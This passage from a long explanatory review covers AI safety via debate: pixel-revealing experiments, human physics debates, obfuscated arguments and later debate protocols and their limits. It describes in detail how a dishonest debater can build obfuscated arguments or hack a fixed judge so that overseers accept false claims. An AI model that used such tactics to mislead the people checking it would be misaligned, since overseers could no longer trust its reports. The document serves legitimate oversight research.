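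The main measure was how often Alice or the consultant committed to the correct answer, since a deployed system would give only the answer it committed to. The researchers also varied how hard the agents optimised. At full strength, an agent always picked the best option for itself. At lower strengths it picked at random from its top few or top few hundred options, and at zero strength it revealed cells at random.

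At zero strength, an agent still commits to the answer that the judge rates highest on average over all 58,905 possible sets of four cells. On ordinary MNIST, this answer is right 93.5% of the time, compared with 60.6% for the judge when it sees one random set, because averaging cancels out many of the judge's mistakes.

With the judge fixed, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Images | Average over random cells | Consultancy, full strength | Debate, full strength |
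|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.5 | 90.4 | 95.3 |
| MNIST, whitened | 94.7 | 72.0 | 93.3 |
| FashionMNIST | 79.4 | 72.6 | 79.6 |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 72.5 | 50.6 | 73.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.1 | 40.9 | 47.8 |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 44.4 | 31.5 | 40.3 |

(The debate figures are for games in which Alice and Bob alternate single cells.)

Consultancy got 3 to 23 points worse as the consultant optimised harder. Debate stayed roughly level, and at full strength it beat consultancy on all six sets of images. But even at its best strength, debate beat the average over random cells by at most 2.9 points, and by less than one point on four of the six sets. The 2018 experiment compared debate with a single random set of pixels, which now looks like an easy baseline.

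Supporters predicted that a fixed judge's verdicts would become more accurate as debaters improved, but the evidence is mixed. On ordinary MNIST, the accuracy of the judge's own classifications, based on the four cells it saw, rose from 60.6% with random play to 89.9% in full-strength debate. On whitened CIFAR-10, it rose only from 31.0% to 33.3%, and the answers Alice committed to became less accurate.

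The researchers think the opponent mainly prevented judge hacking. A consultant working without an opponent can search for the rare set of pixels that makes the judge confident in a wrong answer. When Bob chooses two of the four pixels, Alice can seldom show the judge such a set. The theorem relies on a different mechanism, in which debate lets the judge settle questions it could not settle with only a consultant.

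They tested this reading by training judges on the debates and consultations themselves, with the correct labels, and debate lost its advantage. On MNIST, when the judge could see which answer the agent had committed to, consultancy produced the correct answer 94.4% of the time. When Alice revealed two cells and then Bob revealed two, debate did so 93.4% to 94.1% of the time, depending on the scoring rule. Alternating single cells lowered this to between 88% and 89%, and they have no clear explanation for the drop. On whitened FashionMNIST, debate's best result was less than a percentage point above consultancy.

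The trained judges mostly learned to accept Alice's claims, which was somewhat reasonable because she expected to lose if the cells exposed a claim as false. But hiding who had revealed which cell barely changed these judges' accuracy, so they apparently made little use of the contest between the debaters.

Researchers disagree about whether a fair test should train the judge. Irving and colleagues argued in 2018 that training the judge and debaters together would be a particularly bad test, because it uses correct answers that real supervisors lack. The 2026 researchers accept that their trained judge is unrealistic, but argue that the theory assumes a judge limited only by computing power, which rules out one with correctable biases. Both points seem right. Training the judge gives a better test of the theorem's mechanism, but a fixed judge is closer to a person ruling on questions nobody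 has the answers to.

For the fixed judge, the guard against judge hacking could be valuable. Revealing cells at random would have given developers nearly the same protection in these experiments, but this works only if random evidence is informative. Reading a few random lines of a book, for example, will rarely answer a question about its plot.

The re-run also exposed a problem with letting both debaters choose their answers, as the original proposal does. If Bob had to name an answer before the debaters revealed any cells, he often named the same one as Alice, and neither could then gain from revealing useful cells. When the judge couldn't see their answers, its accuracy on MNIST fell to about 58%, slightly worse than with random cells. Alice's answer was still right about nine times in ten. The researchers suggest that Bob should name his answer only after the judge has seen all the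 cells.

In a last experiment, the agents could attach a one-bit signal to each cell as a simple form of argument. Accuracy barely changed, and the agents mostly used the signals to repeat Alice's answer, which the judge already knew. The researchers suspect that arguments help most when a judge has the facts but not the computing power to work through them. The theorem assumes such a judge, but neither pixel experiment had one.

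## Debates between people and the problem of obfuscated arguments

The theorem in *AI safety via debate* assumes that an honest debater can find any flaw in a liar's case, and the pixel experiments contained no real arguments in which to look for flaws. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tried debate with real arguments by having people play the debaters. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates in which people who understood a physics problem argued about it before judges who did not. They reasoned that a layperson who pays a physicist for answers that look good will get lazy, incorrect ones. If some rules made honesty more profitable for the physicist, similar rules might work for training a model.

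### Physics puzzles before lay judges

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require an understanding of concepts but little calculation. In one, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the reader has to work out what happens to the water level. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. The team wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong, that debaters reliably got right, and that no single decisive argument could settle. They had trouble with a question about slinkies, because they could see in videos what a slinky does but nobody on the team could explain why. They didn't expect debate to work when a debater's only reason was "I have seen it happen".

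In each debate, one person argued honestly for the correct answer and another argued for a wrong one. At first the debaters exchanged free-text statements of up to 350 characters, and the judges were workers from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The team planned to compare the verdicts with two baselines, the judge's answer before reading anything and after reading a single explanation, which might be right or wrong.

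They dropped this plan because even smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably find the right answer. The team decided that honesty needed a clear advantage, not just a statistical edge, so they aimed instead for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. They would run debates, work out how the liar was winning, change the rules and try again. This exposed faults in the rules quickly, but without the baselines it could not show how much debate helped.

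### How liars won, and the rules that answered them

In the early debates, liars mostly won by evasion. In a debate about the iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still be the same if the ice were denser in some places than others. The liar pretended not to understand and asked a new question to take control of the debate. Judges could not keep track of which objections still needed an answer. The team therefore made each debater support an answer with two to four short claims and list objections to the other side's claims. Each later round dealt with only one of the claims disputed in the round before, until the dispute was narrow enough to judge, and the winner of the last round won the debate.

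A dishonest debater could still make several true claims that together gave a false impression, leaving the honest debater no single false claim to attack. The team therefore let debaters argue about which answer the claims supported better.

Breaking arguments into pieces made ambiguity worse. One dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from the iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the tub need not overflow, because the air no longer takes up any room under water. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the tub overflow, but the displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater waited to see which step was attacked, then chose the meaning that made that step true. The honest debater had 250 characters to explain this to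 a judge who knew little physics, and the team expected the problem to get much worse with concepts less familiar than displacement.

The team's answer was cross-examination. The experimenters save a copy of each debater whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which step is under attack, so it can't choose a meaning to protect that step. If the copies all give the same meaning, the honest debater attacks whichever step that meaning makes false. If they disagree, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. People can't be copied, so the team rewound the debate when an answer was surprising, or brought in a teammate who had seen only the earlier rounds. In theory, cross-examination also extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class of problems where the evidence for a "yes" may be exponentially long.

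Dishonest debaters also kept returning to the same question, so that the debate never reached a claim the judge could assess. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said this was as worrying as losing, because a method that always ends in a draw is useless. Under the new rule, a debater had to give up a small part of their score to choose the next claim. Suppose each choice deducts one point and a win is worth 20. An honest debater who knows where the error is and needs ten choices to reach it gains ten points overall. A dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument loses a point with each choice and never finds an error.

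Honest debaters are often unsure, so the team let both sides state probabilities, but this allowed liars to win by overstating their confidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the liar says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever's number is closer to the outcome, the liar wins 98 times in 100. The team switched to a logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Under this rule, the liar gains about 0.02 points on the honest debater when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false. Over 100 such claims, the liar ends up more than eight points behind on average.

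The team also had to change how it chose judges. Workers hired online were often inattentive, so it accepted only those who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly. Candidates also had to get at least one easy physics problem wrong, to make sure that the debate questions would be hard for them.

By August 2020 the debate rules seemed good enough for people to try to break them. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, Barnes invited people who were "very good at argumentation and deception" to try to beat trained honest debaters. The judges had five minutes to read the final round. Barnes expected an honest debater to win if they understood the answer and had practised a little.

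### A flaw that neither debater can find

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported a tactic that none of their rules could stop. The liar gives a long argument for a false answer. Both debaters know the answer is false, so at least one step must be wrong, but neither knows which. The argument is so long that they are unlikely to find the wrong step by checking a few. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

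They describe how a liar can build an obfuscated argument. The liar starts with the answer to defend and picks a related subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim has to sound like something an honest debater might say, and it has to be strong enough to support the answer if everyone accepts it. The liar then claims that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer. The liar defends each of these claims with a new subclaim chosen in the same way, and keeps repeating the process.

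A version in formal logic shows why this hides the flaw. Suppose F is false, and the liar picks a statement A that neither debater can assess. The liar claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So claim 2 is false if A is true, and claim 1 is false if A is false. Exactly one of the claims is false, and each is equally likely to be. To defend claim 1, the liar picks another uncertain statement, B, and claims "if B, then A" and "if (if B, then A), then A". If A is true, both are true. If A is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on B. The liar splits claim 2 in the same way with a third statement, C.

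There are now four claims. One is false, and each of the four is equally likely to be that one. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims and still only one is false, so an honest debater has to admit that any particular claim is 99.9% likely to be true.

### What the judge can learn from checking

Suppose a judge faces an argument of 1,000 steps and thinks it equally likely that all are right or exactly one is wrong. The judge picks 20 steps at random and checks them perfectly. If there is a flaw, the judge has a 2% chance of finding it. If all 20 steps are fine, the chance that the argument is sound rises only from 50% to about 50.5%, because a flawed argument would pass the same check 98% of the time. To become 90% confident, the judge would need to check 889 steps and find nothing wrong.

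Debate was supposed to spare the judge this work. When Alice overstated the number of primes, Bob knew at each stage which half of the range had the false count, and he challenged that half. Ten such choices narrow 1,024 steps to one. If Bob has to guess at every stage, he reaches the bad step in about one of 1,024 debates. Under the rule about paying to choose, he would pay ten times for almost no chance of winning.

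Barnes and colleagues had already described a case like this in their account of the 2019 work. Suppose both debaters know how many numbers in a huge range have some property, but can count exactly only in small ranges and must estimate for ranges in between. The liar adds eight to the true total and spreads the excess evenly over the two halves. Neither half looks wrong, because the excess is smaller than the error in anyone's estimate. Suppose the debate keeps halving the range until it reaches one of 1,024 small ranges, and eight of those have a count that is too high by one. An honest debater who guesses which half to pick each time has less than a 1% chance of reaching one of the eight.

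Some long arguments avoid this problem. Suppose an argument of 1,000 steps can reach a false conclusion only if at least 100 of its steps are wrong. If 100 were wrong, checking 20 steps at random would find an error about 88% of the time, so finding none would raise a 50% probability that the conclusion is true to about 89%. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument if it is short enough to search for a single flaw, or if it would take many flaws to make it fail, which excludes long arguments that depend on every step.

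### RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration is a debate about whether RSA-2048 has any factors apart from 1 and itself. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes. Computers can quickly show that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard.

The honest debater says that the number has factors, runs a test that shows this, and proves that the test is reliable. The liar says that it has none, and claims both that no factor is smaller than some number X and that no factor lies between X and the square root of RSA-2048. The liar chooses X so that either claim seems equally likely to be the false one. (In Barnes and Christiano's version, the second claim is that no factor is greater than X. The puzzle needs the square root as an upper limit because the larger of the two factors always lies above it.)

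The honest debater knows that one of the claims is false but not which. Anyone who could tell which for every X could factor the number by halving the range about 1,000 times to find the smaller factor. But the liar can also claim that the honest debater's proof contains a wrong step and that they don't know which one it is.

The example shows the symmetry between the debaters, but Barnes and Christiano don't believe it would defeat debate in practice. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater might persuade the judge that mistakes are much easier to find in a proof about a primality test than in a claim about factoring. If nobody finds a mistake in the proof, that counts in its favour, but failing to find one in the liar's two claims means little. The judge could also learn to reject any argument that depends on a problem known to be this hard. Filan made a similar point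 in the interview, and Barnes agreed that the honest proof would probably be short enough to check.

### Pipes, icebergs and a ball on a string

A more natural case came up in 2019, when Barnes played both sides of a debate about two pipes that squirt water. She believed that without friction both would squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the liar, she could argue that one pipe squirts further:

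1. Where water flows faster its pressure is lower, as long as no energy is lost (Bernoulli's principle).
2. The pressure is therefore higher in one pipe than in the other.
3. Higher pressure makes water squirt further.

The honest debater was fairly sure that this was wrong but could not say where the error was. It is probably in the third step. Slow water at high pressure and fast water at low pressure can carry the same energy, and if they do, they leave the pipes at the same speed. One well-informed debater missed this flaw, but a physicist might notice it quickly, so the example does not show that nobody could have found it.

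The perpetual motion argument might well have convinced a judge anyway. The team did not want to rely on that, because the judge would then have to weigh two whole arguments against each other, and debate is meant to reduce the question to one small claim.

By December 2020 Barnes and Christiano had built larger examples about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They drew each as a tree, with the liar's answer at the top and supporting questions and answers below. In one tree, the liar supports the false answer "It speeds up" by answering "yes" to two questions, then supports those answers with further questions and answers. The flaw might be a wrong answer anywhere in the tree, or a place where the answers below don't support the one above. Barnes and Christiano found no easy way to locate the flaw except to check every node, and near the top they could not tell which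 half of the tree contained it. They thought they could build such an argument for every physics question they had studied.

### Why the honest debater cannot expose the trick

Honest arguments written for a layperson can also be long and fail if any step fails, so a judge can't identify the liar by these features alone. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of one honest argument as a tree and already had around 30 nodes. At the bottom of the tree, the debaters' biggest disagreement was over whether a claim was about 100% or 96% likely to be true. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of an answer to side with the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to ask.

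The honest debater could also object that nobody would come to believe the answer by such a route, but the same is true of many honest arguments. A physicist who sees the answer at once, after years of solving similar problems, still has to give the judge a longer argument in steps the judge can follow.

A reader of the December post suggested holding a separate debate about whether an argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed this was the natural next step, but she expected the honest debater's reasons to be hard to defend, since they might amount to "I have done a lot of these problems, and this way of setting them up gets messy". She told Filan that she might find an argument in mechanics fishy because energy arguments are usually simpler, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like. The judge of a superhuman debater would have no idea either on most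 subjects.

The judge sees a complicated argument that one debater says is very probably sound and the other says probably has a mistake somewhere. Every step the judge checks is right if the argument is honest, but almost every step is also right if it is obfuscated.

### How much the experiments support

The evidence for this is a handful of examples. The December post names only about a dozen people who worked on the project or took part in debates, and some of them had helped to design the rules they were testing. The rules kept changing, so no fixed version had a long trial. There was no control group, and the team had no figure for how often judges would have fallen for an obfuscated argument under the final rules. Barnes told Filan that "we haven't robustly experimentally shown" that liars can do this. The team had written several such arguments, reviewed them and judged that someone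 who practised could become good at it. Showing the arguments to other experts to see if they could find the flaws would have been a good and fairly easy experiment, but when a reader asked whether the team had done so, Barnes answered "Not systematically".

It is also unclear whether obfuscated arguments would be a bigger or smaller problem with models in place of people. Barnes thought people might not be naturally very good at building such arguments, in which case models trained to win could be much better at it. But two copies of one model know the same things, so an honest copy might detect tricks a human opponent would miss. Barnes also hoped debate training would reward models for reasoning in ways they can explain.

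Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that perfect play might require more computation than any debater has. Barnes and Christiano claim only to have added that people arguing in ordinary language can often create such situations, in a form that is hard to tell from honest argument. Their examples make this plausible for physics but give little evidence of how common the problem would be in fields such as medicine or law, where arguments may depend less on every step being right.

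### What was left of the 2018 hope

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debaters using clever shortcuts could guide a judge through an argument far too long for anyone to write out, by examining only the disputed parts. They now call this hope "overly optimistic". If the honest debater has limited computing power, people can trust essentially only the conclusions it could verify with that power.

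In complexity terms, the limit for debaters of limited power is the class MA (Merlin-Arthur). Merlin sends a proof of reasonable length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time, using random choices and with a small risk of error. MA is close to NP, the class of problems a judge can decide with a single adviser, so almost all of the gain from adding an opponent disappears, at least in the worst case.

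Debate could still be useful within this limit, because a model that has learned to imitate a human judge could check many more steps than a person has time for. Barnes and Christiano point out that if developers have enough computation to check every step, they don't need complicated debate rules. Both debaters can write out their whole arguments, and the imitation judge can look for mistakes. People could then trust some arguments that are too long for anyone to follow unaided, but only if those arguments are short compared with the computation used in training. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) later formalized the worst case, showing that if exactly one intermediate answer is wrong and neither debater knows which, the opponent has to check them all, so splitting up the problem saves no work.

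Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions fall outside the limit. An expert can often be 90% confident in an answer but unable to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could verify at every step.

Amplification has the same weakness, although no participant is trying to deceive. The person or model in charge may split a question into subquestions that the assistants can't answer reliably. One bad subanswer can then make the final answer wrong, while the team's work looks just like work that led to a right answer. Barnes wrote in reply to a reader that overseers can't always tell the two apart without unpacking the entire tree of subquestions.

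Barnes and Christiano think this leaves two options. Researchers can look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws, or they can find a way to trust what a model has learned from data without asking it to argue for each conclusion. Barnes described one idea of the second kind, called imitative generalization, to Filan. Suppose a model has to name dog breeds, and every husky in its training photographs stands on snow. It may learn to label any dog on snow a husky. In imitative generalization, the system searches for written instructions that help people label the photographs correctly, and people judge whether those instructions are sensible. They would reject "look for snow" and accept "look for a grey, fluffy, wolf-like dog", even if both fitted the photographs equally well. For harder subjects the instructions would be too long for anyone to read, so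 debate would help people assess them. Barnes said the team had no version that seemed likely to work in practice.

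## How debate theory was revised after obfuscated arguments

Under the original rules, an honest debater who can't find the flaw in a long false argument loses, even if both debaters know there is a flaw. Since 2023, theorists have proposed three new sets of rules to deal with this. They judge each set by whether it is sound, meaning a dishonest debater can't get false claims accepted, and complete, meaning an honest debater can get true claims accepted. Soundness alone isn't enough, because a judge who rejected every claim would satisfy it.

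### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed doubly-efficient debate in 2023. Their example is a model that drafts contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, but no developer can pay lawyers to read every draft a model writes in training. In outline, the debate goes like this:

1. Alice gives her answer and writes out the whole argument for it, in steps small enough for a person to judge.
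2. Bob reads all of it and either accepts it or points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step. If it is wrong, Alice loses.

Alice has written down every step of the argument, so Bob can read them all and predict how a person would judge each one, instead of having to guess which half contains the flaw. Only the disputed step goes to a real person, so the number of human judgements stays the same however long the contract is.

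The honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. For an argument that takes a million steps to check, the debaters' work is roughly 20 million steps, up to a constant factor. Another theorem covers human judgements that vary at random, which the 2018 theory could not handle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues justify having an opponent by noting that the classic theorems about checking a single powerful adviser fail when correctness depends on human judgements that nobody can reduce to a formula. Competition between two debaters avoids this problem.

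The drawback is that Alice must be able to write out a complete argument that people could check. If she wrote a large change to a program, she would have to document how and why every piece works and answer every plausible objection in advance. Debate is therefore still subject to the limit that Barnes and Christiano described in 2020.

### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, tries to bring back short debates about long arguments. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give a corrected version. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator, who only has to say how likely each claim is:

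1. Alice makes a claim, and Bob states the probability that it is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. Bob's new figures imply a probability for the original claim. If it differs from his earlier figure in the direction Alice predicted, she gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses it.
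5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the process repeats with higher stakes.
6. A person judges the last claim, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from that judgement.

Alice also gets a small reward at the start, which is larger on average the more Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

Suppose Alice makes a false claim and splits it into ten subclaims that must all be true for it to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither Alice nor her opponent, Bob, knows which. Under the old rules, Bob had to identify the false subclaim, and he had a one in ten chance of guessing it. Under the revised rules, he can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. He can then consistently hold that each subclaim is 90% likely to be true and that the original claim is certainly false.

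Alice now has to pick a subclaim and bet against Bob's 90%. If she bets that 90% is too low and the judge then rules on that subclaim, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. She doesn't know which subclaim is flawed, which used to protect her but now keeps her from finding a mistake in Bob's estimates.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice adopts, some version of Bob can give probabilities that she can't tell from the truth, on average over the questions. This Bob needs more computation than Alice, and the bound on his computation contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims. That factor is about a billion for ten subclaims, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time. The proof constructs Bob using the correct answers, which nobody would have in practice, so it shows that a good enough Bob exists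 but not that training would find him.

### The stability condition

Bob could use the same tactic against an honest Alice. Suppose all ten of her subclaims are true, and he again says that one of them is false. He is completely wrong about the original claim but off by only ten percentage points on each subclaim. If he repeats the tactic, his error shrinks to one point in the second round and a tenth of a point in the third, so Alice can catch him only in a tiny error.

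The protocol therefore guarantees an honest Alice a win only if her argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if changing the answer to each subclaim with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε, so a lower ρ means a more stable argument. The value of ρ is 10 for an argument with ten subclaims that must all be true, and 1,000 for a proof that depends on each of a thousand steps.

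An argument from many separate pieces of evidence can be much more stable. Suppose 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. Support would fall to half only if 15 of the 60 were wrong. Bob can make the claim look false only if his estimates for the 60 studies are off by an average of 25 percentage points, so ρ is 4.

Alice must also know the answers to her subclaims. If both conditions hold for almost every question, Alice answers almost every question correctly at equilibrium. The theorem uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds his best reply, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training Bob several times for each time they train Alice.

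An unstable argument loses even if it is correct, because the protocol can't distinguish it from an obfuscated one. Mathematical proofs are often unstable in this way. One suggestion is to have debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a program that checks proofs, and use prover-estimator debate only for less exact claims.

The main theorem in the 2025 version contained an error because its definition of stability used conditional probabilities of the subclaims. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version includes them among its authors.

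### Should the result change anyone's mind?

When the 2025 version came out, Barnes praised the formal work but did not think it should much change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the title a bit misleading. The 2026 version keeps the title, though its abstract claims only to mitigate the problem.

According to one reply, Barnes might already have thought of obfuscation as a problem only for completeness, but most other people who knew about the problem should see the result as significant. For anyone who had feared that liars could use obfuscated arguments to get false claims accepted, rules that prevent this with manageable drawbacks are good news.

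Barnes answered that she had always seen obfuscated arguments as a problem of completeness, because a judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty in 2020 was telling honest long arguments from dishonest ones, and she did not think the new protocol did this for the examples she and Christiano had given.

She seems right about those examples. Many of the honest physics arguments needed every step to be right, so prover-estimator debate would reject them along with the false ones. But the protocol is still better than ignoring every long argument, because it can accept one that rests on plenty of separate evidence without anyone checking all of it.

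Barnes saw two remaining hopes. One was that obfuscated arguments seldom matter in practice, either because they are hard to build or because honest debaters can usually find a short, stable argument for what they know. She acknowledged that the honest debaters in her experiments might have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she thought counterexamples to this hope were easy to find, such as a model that has learned to translate a language without seeing translations.

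The other hope is a protocol that can tell whether the debaters could find a flaw in an argument if it had one. This would be true of the honest proof about RSA-2048 but not of the liar's argument. Even such a protocol would leave out anything a model has learned but can't support with an argument people understand.

Barnes and the protocol's designers agreed that the next step was more experiments. One designer said that experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscation. Barnes wanted experiments to use well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and to test whether debate gives the right answer very reliably, which is a higher standard than beating a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

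Another participant proposed debates about whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, with the proof hidden from the judge. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest debater would have to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally use. It is unclear what would count as independent evidence on such a question of taste.

### A simpler protocol and a lower bound

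Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, published in October, give simpler rules for the same class of stable arguments:

1. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Her answers must support the claim.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses at once.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way.
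4. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last subclaim. Alice wins if her answer matches the judgement.

Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 papers support a statistical assumption, and names 66 that she says do. If most papers don't support it, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob then has about a one in four chance of finding a mistake by picking one of the 66 at random, even if he knows nothing about the subject. But if she names only 50, a single mistake could overturn the conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules let him reject that argument as too sensitive.

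The chance of catching a lie shrinks with each round. If the chance is one in four per round, Bob reaches a false claim in at least one of every 64 three-round debates on average. An honest Alice who knows the answers never loses, so a single loss is enough to expose a lie, and 300 debates would catch one about 99% of the time. With 99 subclaims at each split, the full argument would have 970,299 claims at its lowest level. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgement, but the debaters would have to work through the full argument.

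This protocol improves on prover-estimator debate in two ways. Its guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, so Bob no longer needs a reply tailored to Alice's strategy, which should make training easier.

The opponent, Bob, only makes a calculation and a random choice, though, and an ordinary program could do both for the judge. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), by Chen, Kalai and Xi, presents methods that use no opponent. One of its methods requires a computation that still gives the right answer when a small fraction of the human judgements are corrupted, and Li and colleagues show that this condition is closely related to low sensitivity.

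They also prove that, with sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, any protocol of this kind needs a number of human judgements proportional to ρ^d to check the argument reliably. If an argument depends on every subclaim, ρ equals the number of subclaims, and the checker must examine a fixed share of the whole tree. This supports Barnes's point about completeness, because no protocol in this framework can establish a truth with few human judgements if the only arguments for it are fragile.

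The proof treats human judgement as a black box that can be queried but not inspected. It also assumes Bob knows nothing about the subclaims except what he learns by asking. Li and colleagues wonder whether a protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, an idea close to Barnes's second hope. They think it implausible that anyone could inspect human judgement by "reading the code".

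### The judge's time and the judge's mistakes

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how little of a debate a judge has to read. It again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every elementary operation in a calculation, and the other, Bob, gives the position of one that he says is wrong. For a million operations, the judge reads 23 bits, of which 20 give the position and three give the disputed result and its two inputs.

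Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the judge can decide any problem that efficient debate can decide while reading a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. They put this number at about 20 for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem, but that is only the minimum for a question that depends on the whole input. For the same input, their method needs up to 63 bits if verifying the debate takes n³ operations, where n is the input's length in bits. This is still tiny, but nobody yet knows whether the result holds for debaters with limited computing power.

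Because the judge reads so little, it has to judge that part correctly. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that formal analyses of debate treat human judgements as the definition of a correct answer. If every judge believes that 91 is prime, these analyses count that answer as correct, even though 91 is 7 × 13. Doubly-efficient debate can cope with random variation in judgements, but not with mistakes that people share.

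*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) makes the practical version of this point, that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it. It notes that even trained judges make statistical errors and show anchoring, giving too much weight to the first figure they hear. A jury helps only if its members make different mistakes. If 11 jurors are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 92% of the time.

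Zhang and colleagues let the checker make mistakes, but in a setting with one model and no opponent. A person runs a series of small checks on the model's claim, rejects it if any check fails and accepts it once enough have passed. For one check, someone reviewing a conference schedule might pick a requirement at random and see whether the schedule meets it.

Extra checks make a false claim less likely to be accepted, but they also give the person more chances to reject a true one by mistake. Suppose a false claim passes each check at most half the time, even allowing for the person's errors. It passes all of five checks at most about 3% of the time, and all of ten at most 0.1%. If the person handles each check of a true claim correctly 95% of the time, the true claim passes all of five checks 77% of the time, but all of ten only 60%.

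Splitting the work can still be worthwhile if people find small checks much easier to do properly. Zhang and colleagues' simulations did not test this, because they used only language models. Their guarantees also require a known limit on how often a false claim passes, which is easy to find for a schedule but hard for a claim about something like the long-term effects of a policy.

### What a safety case would have to show

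A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving, outlines one that would combine theory with experiments. It suggests taking a pretrained language model and training it further through debates that meet the theory's requirements, but does not test this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer prover-estimator debate as a contribution to the theory, and say the sketch has "a lot more holes to fill". Their own results leave at least these premises to establish:

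- The important questions have stable arguments, and the debaters know the answers to the subclaims in them.
- Training finds something close to the equilibrium in the theorem, including a Bob good enough to answer Alice.
- People's judgements at the end of the debates have no systematic errors, or the protocol can correct for them.
- Debaters can't use their choice of subclaims to pass hidden information.
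- Users can tolerate some wrong answers, since the guarantee holds only on average.

Guan and Hou (2026) tested the premise about training in *When Debate Fails*, a paper for a symposium of AAAI, an association of AI researchers. They trained both debaters from the same small language model, Llama 3.2 with one billion weights, and later tried versions of Llama with three and eight billion. The debaters argued about whether a proposed answer to a question about a long passage was correct. Larger models stood in for the human judge.

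Guan and Hou updated Bob after every batch of debates and Alice after every fifth batch. They trained Bob directly on the larger models' verdicts on each subclaim, rather than using the payoffs from the original protocol. Having these verdicts should have made his task easier than in a real case, where nobody has them.

Neither debater learned much. Bob's probabilities did not steadily improve, and his accuracy stayed around 60%. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her behaviour barely changed. In a sample debate between the three-billion-parameter models, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and Bob gave probabilities near 50% for almost everything, even though he had the passage. The largest model took four days for 120 rounds of training and did no better.

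Guan and Hou do not regard this as a refutation of prover-estimator debate. They call the failures structural rather than a result of scale, which is hard to reconcile with the likely causes they list, including small models and short debates. Alice hardly changed in training, so she had barely started to learn the game and had not reached a bad equilibrium. The experiment shows that small models don't automatically satisfy the theory's assumptions, but it provides little evidence about more capable ones.

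It also did not measure obfuscation, the problem the protocol was designed to solve. Guan and Hou propose first making the judge's verdicts reliable and training Bob separately until his probabilities are accurate. They would then train the two together and try long arguments with hidden flaws.

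## Experiments in which people judge debates

From 2022, other researchers ran debates with fixed rules and a baseline, both of which OpenAI's physics debates had lacked. The baseline was consultancy, judges who saw no arguments, or the judges' own earlier answers. In each experiment, one debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one, and nobody trained a model on the verdicts.

### Arguments about a text the judge can skim

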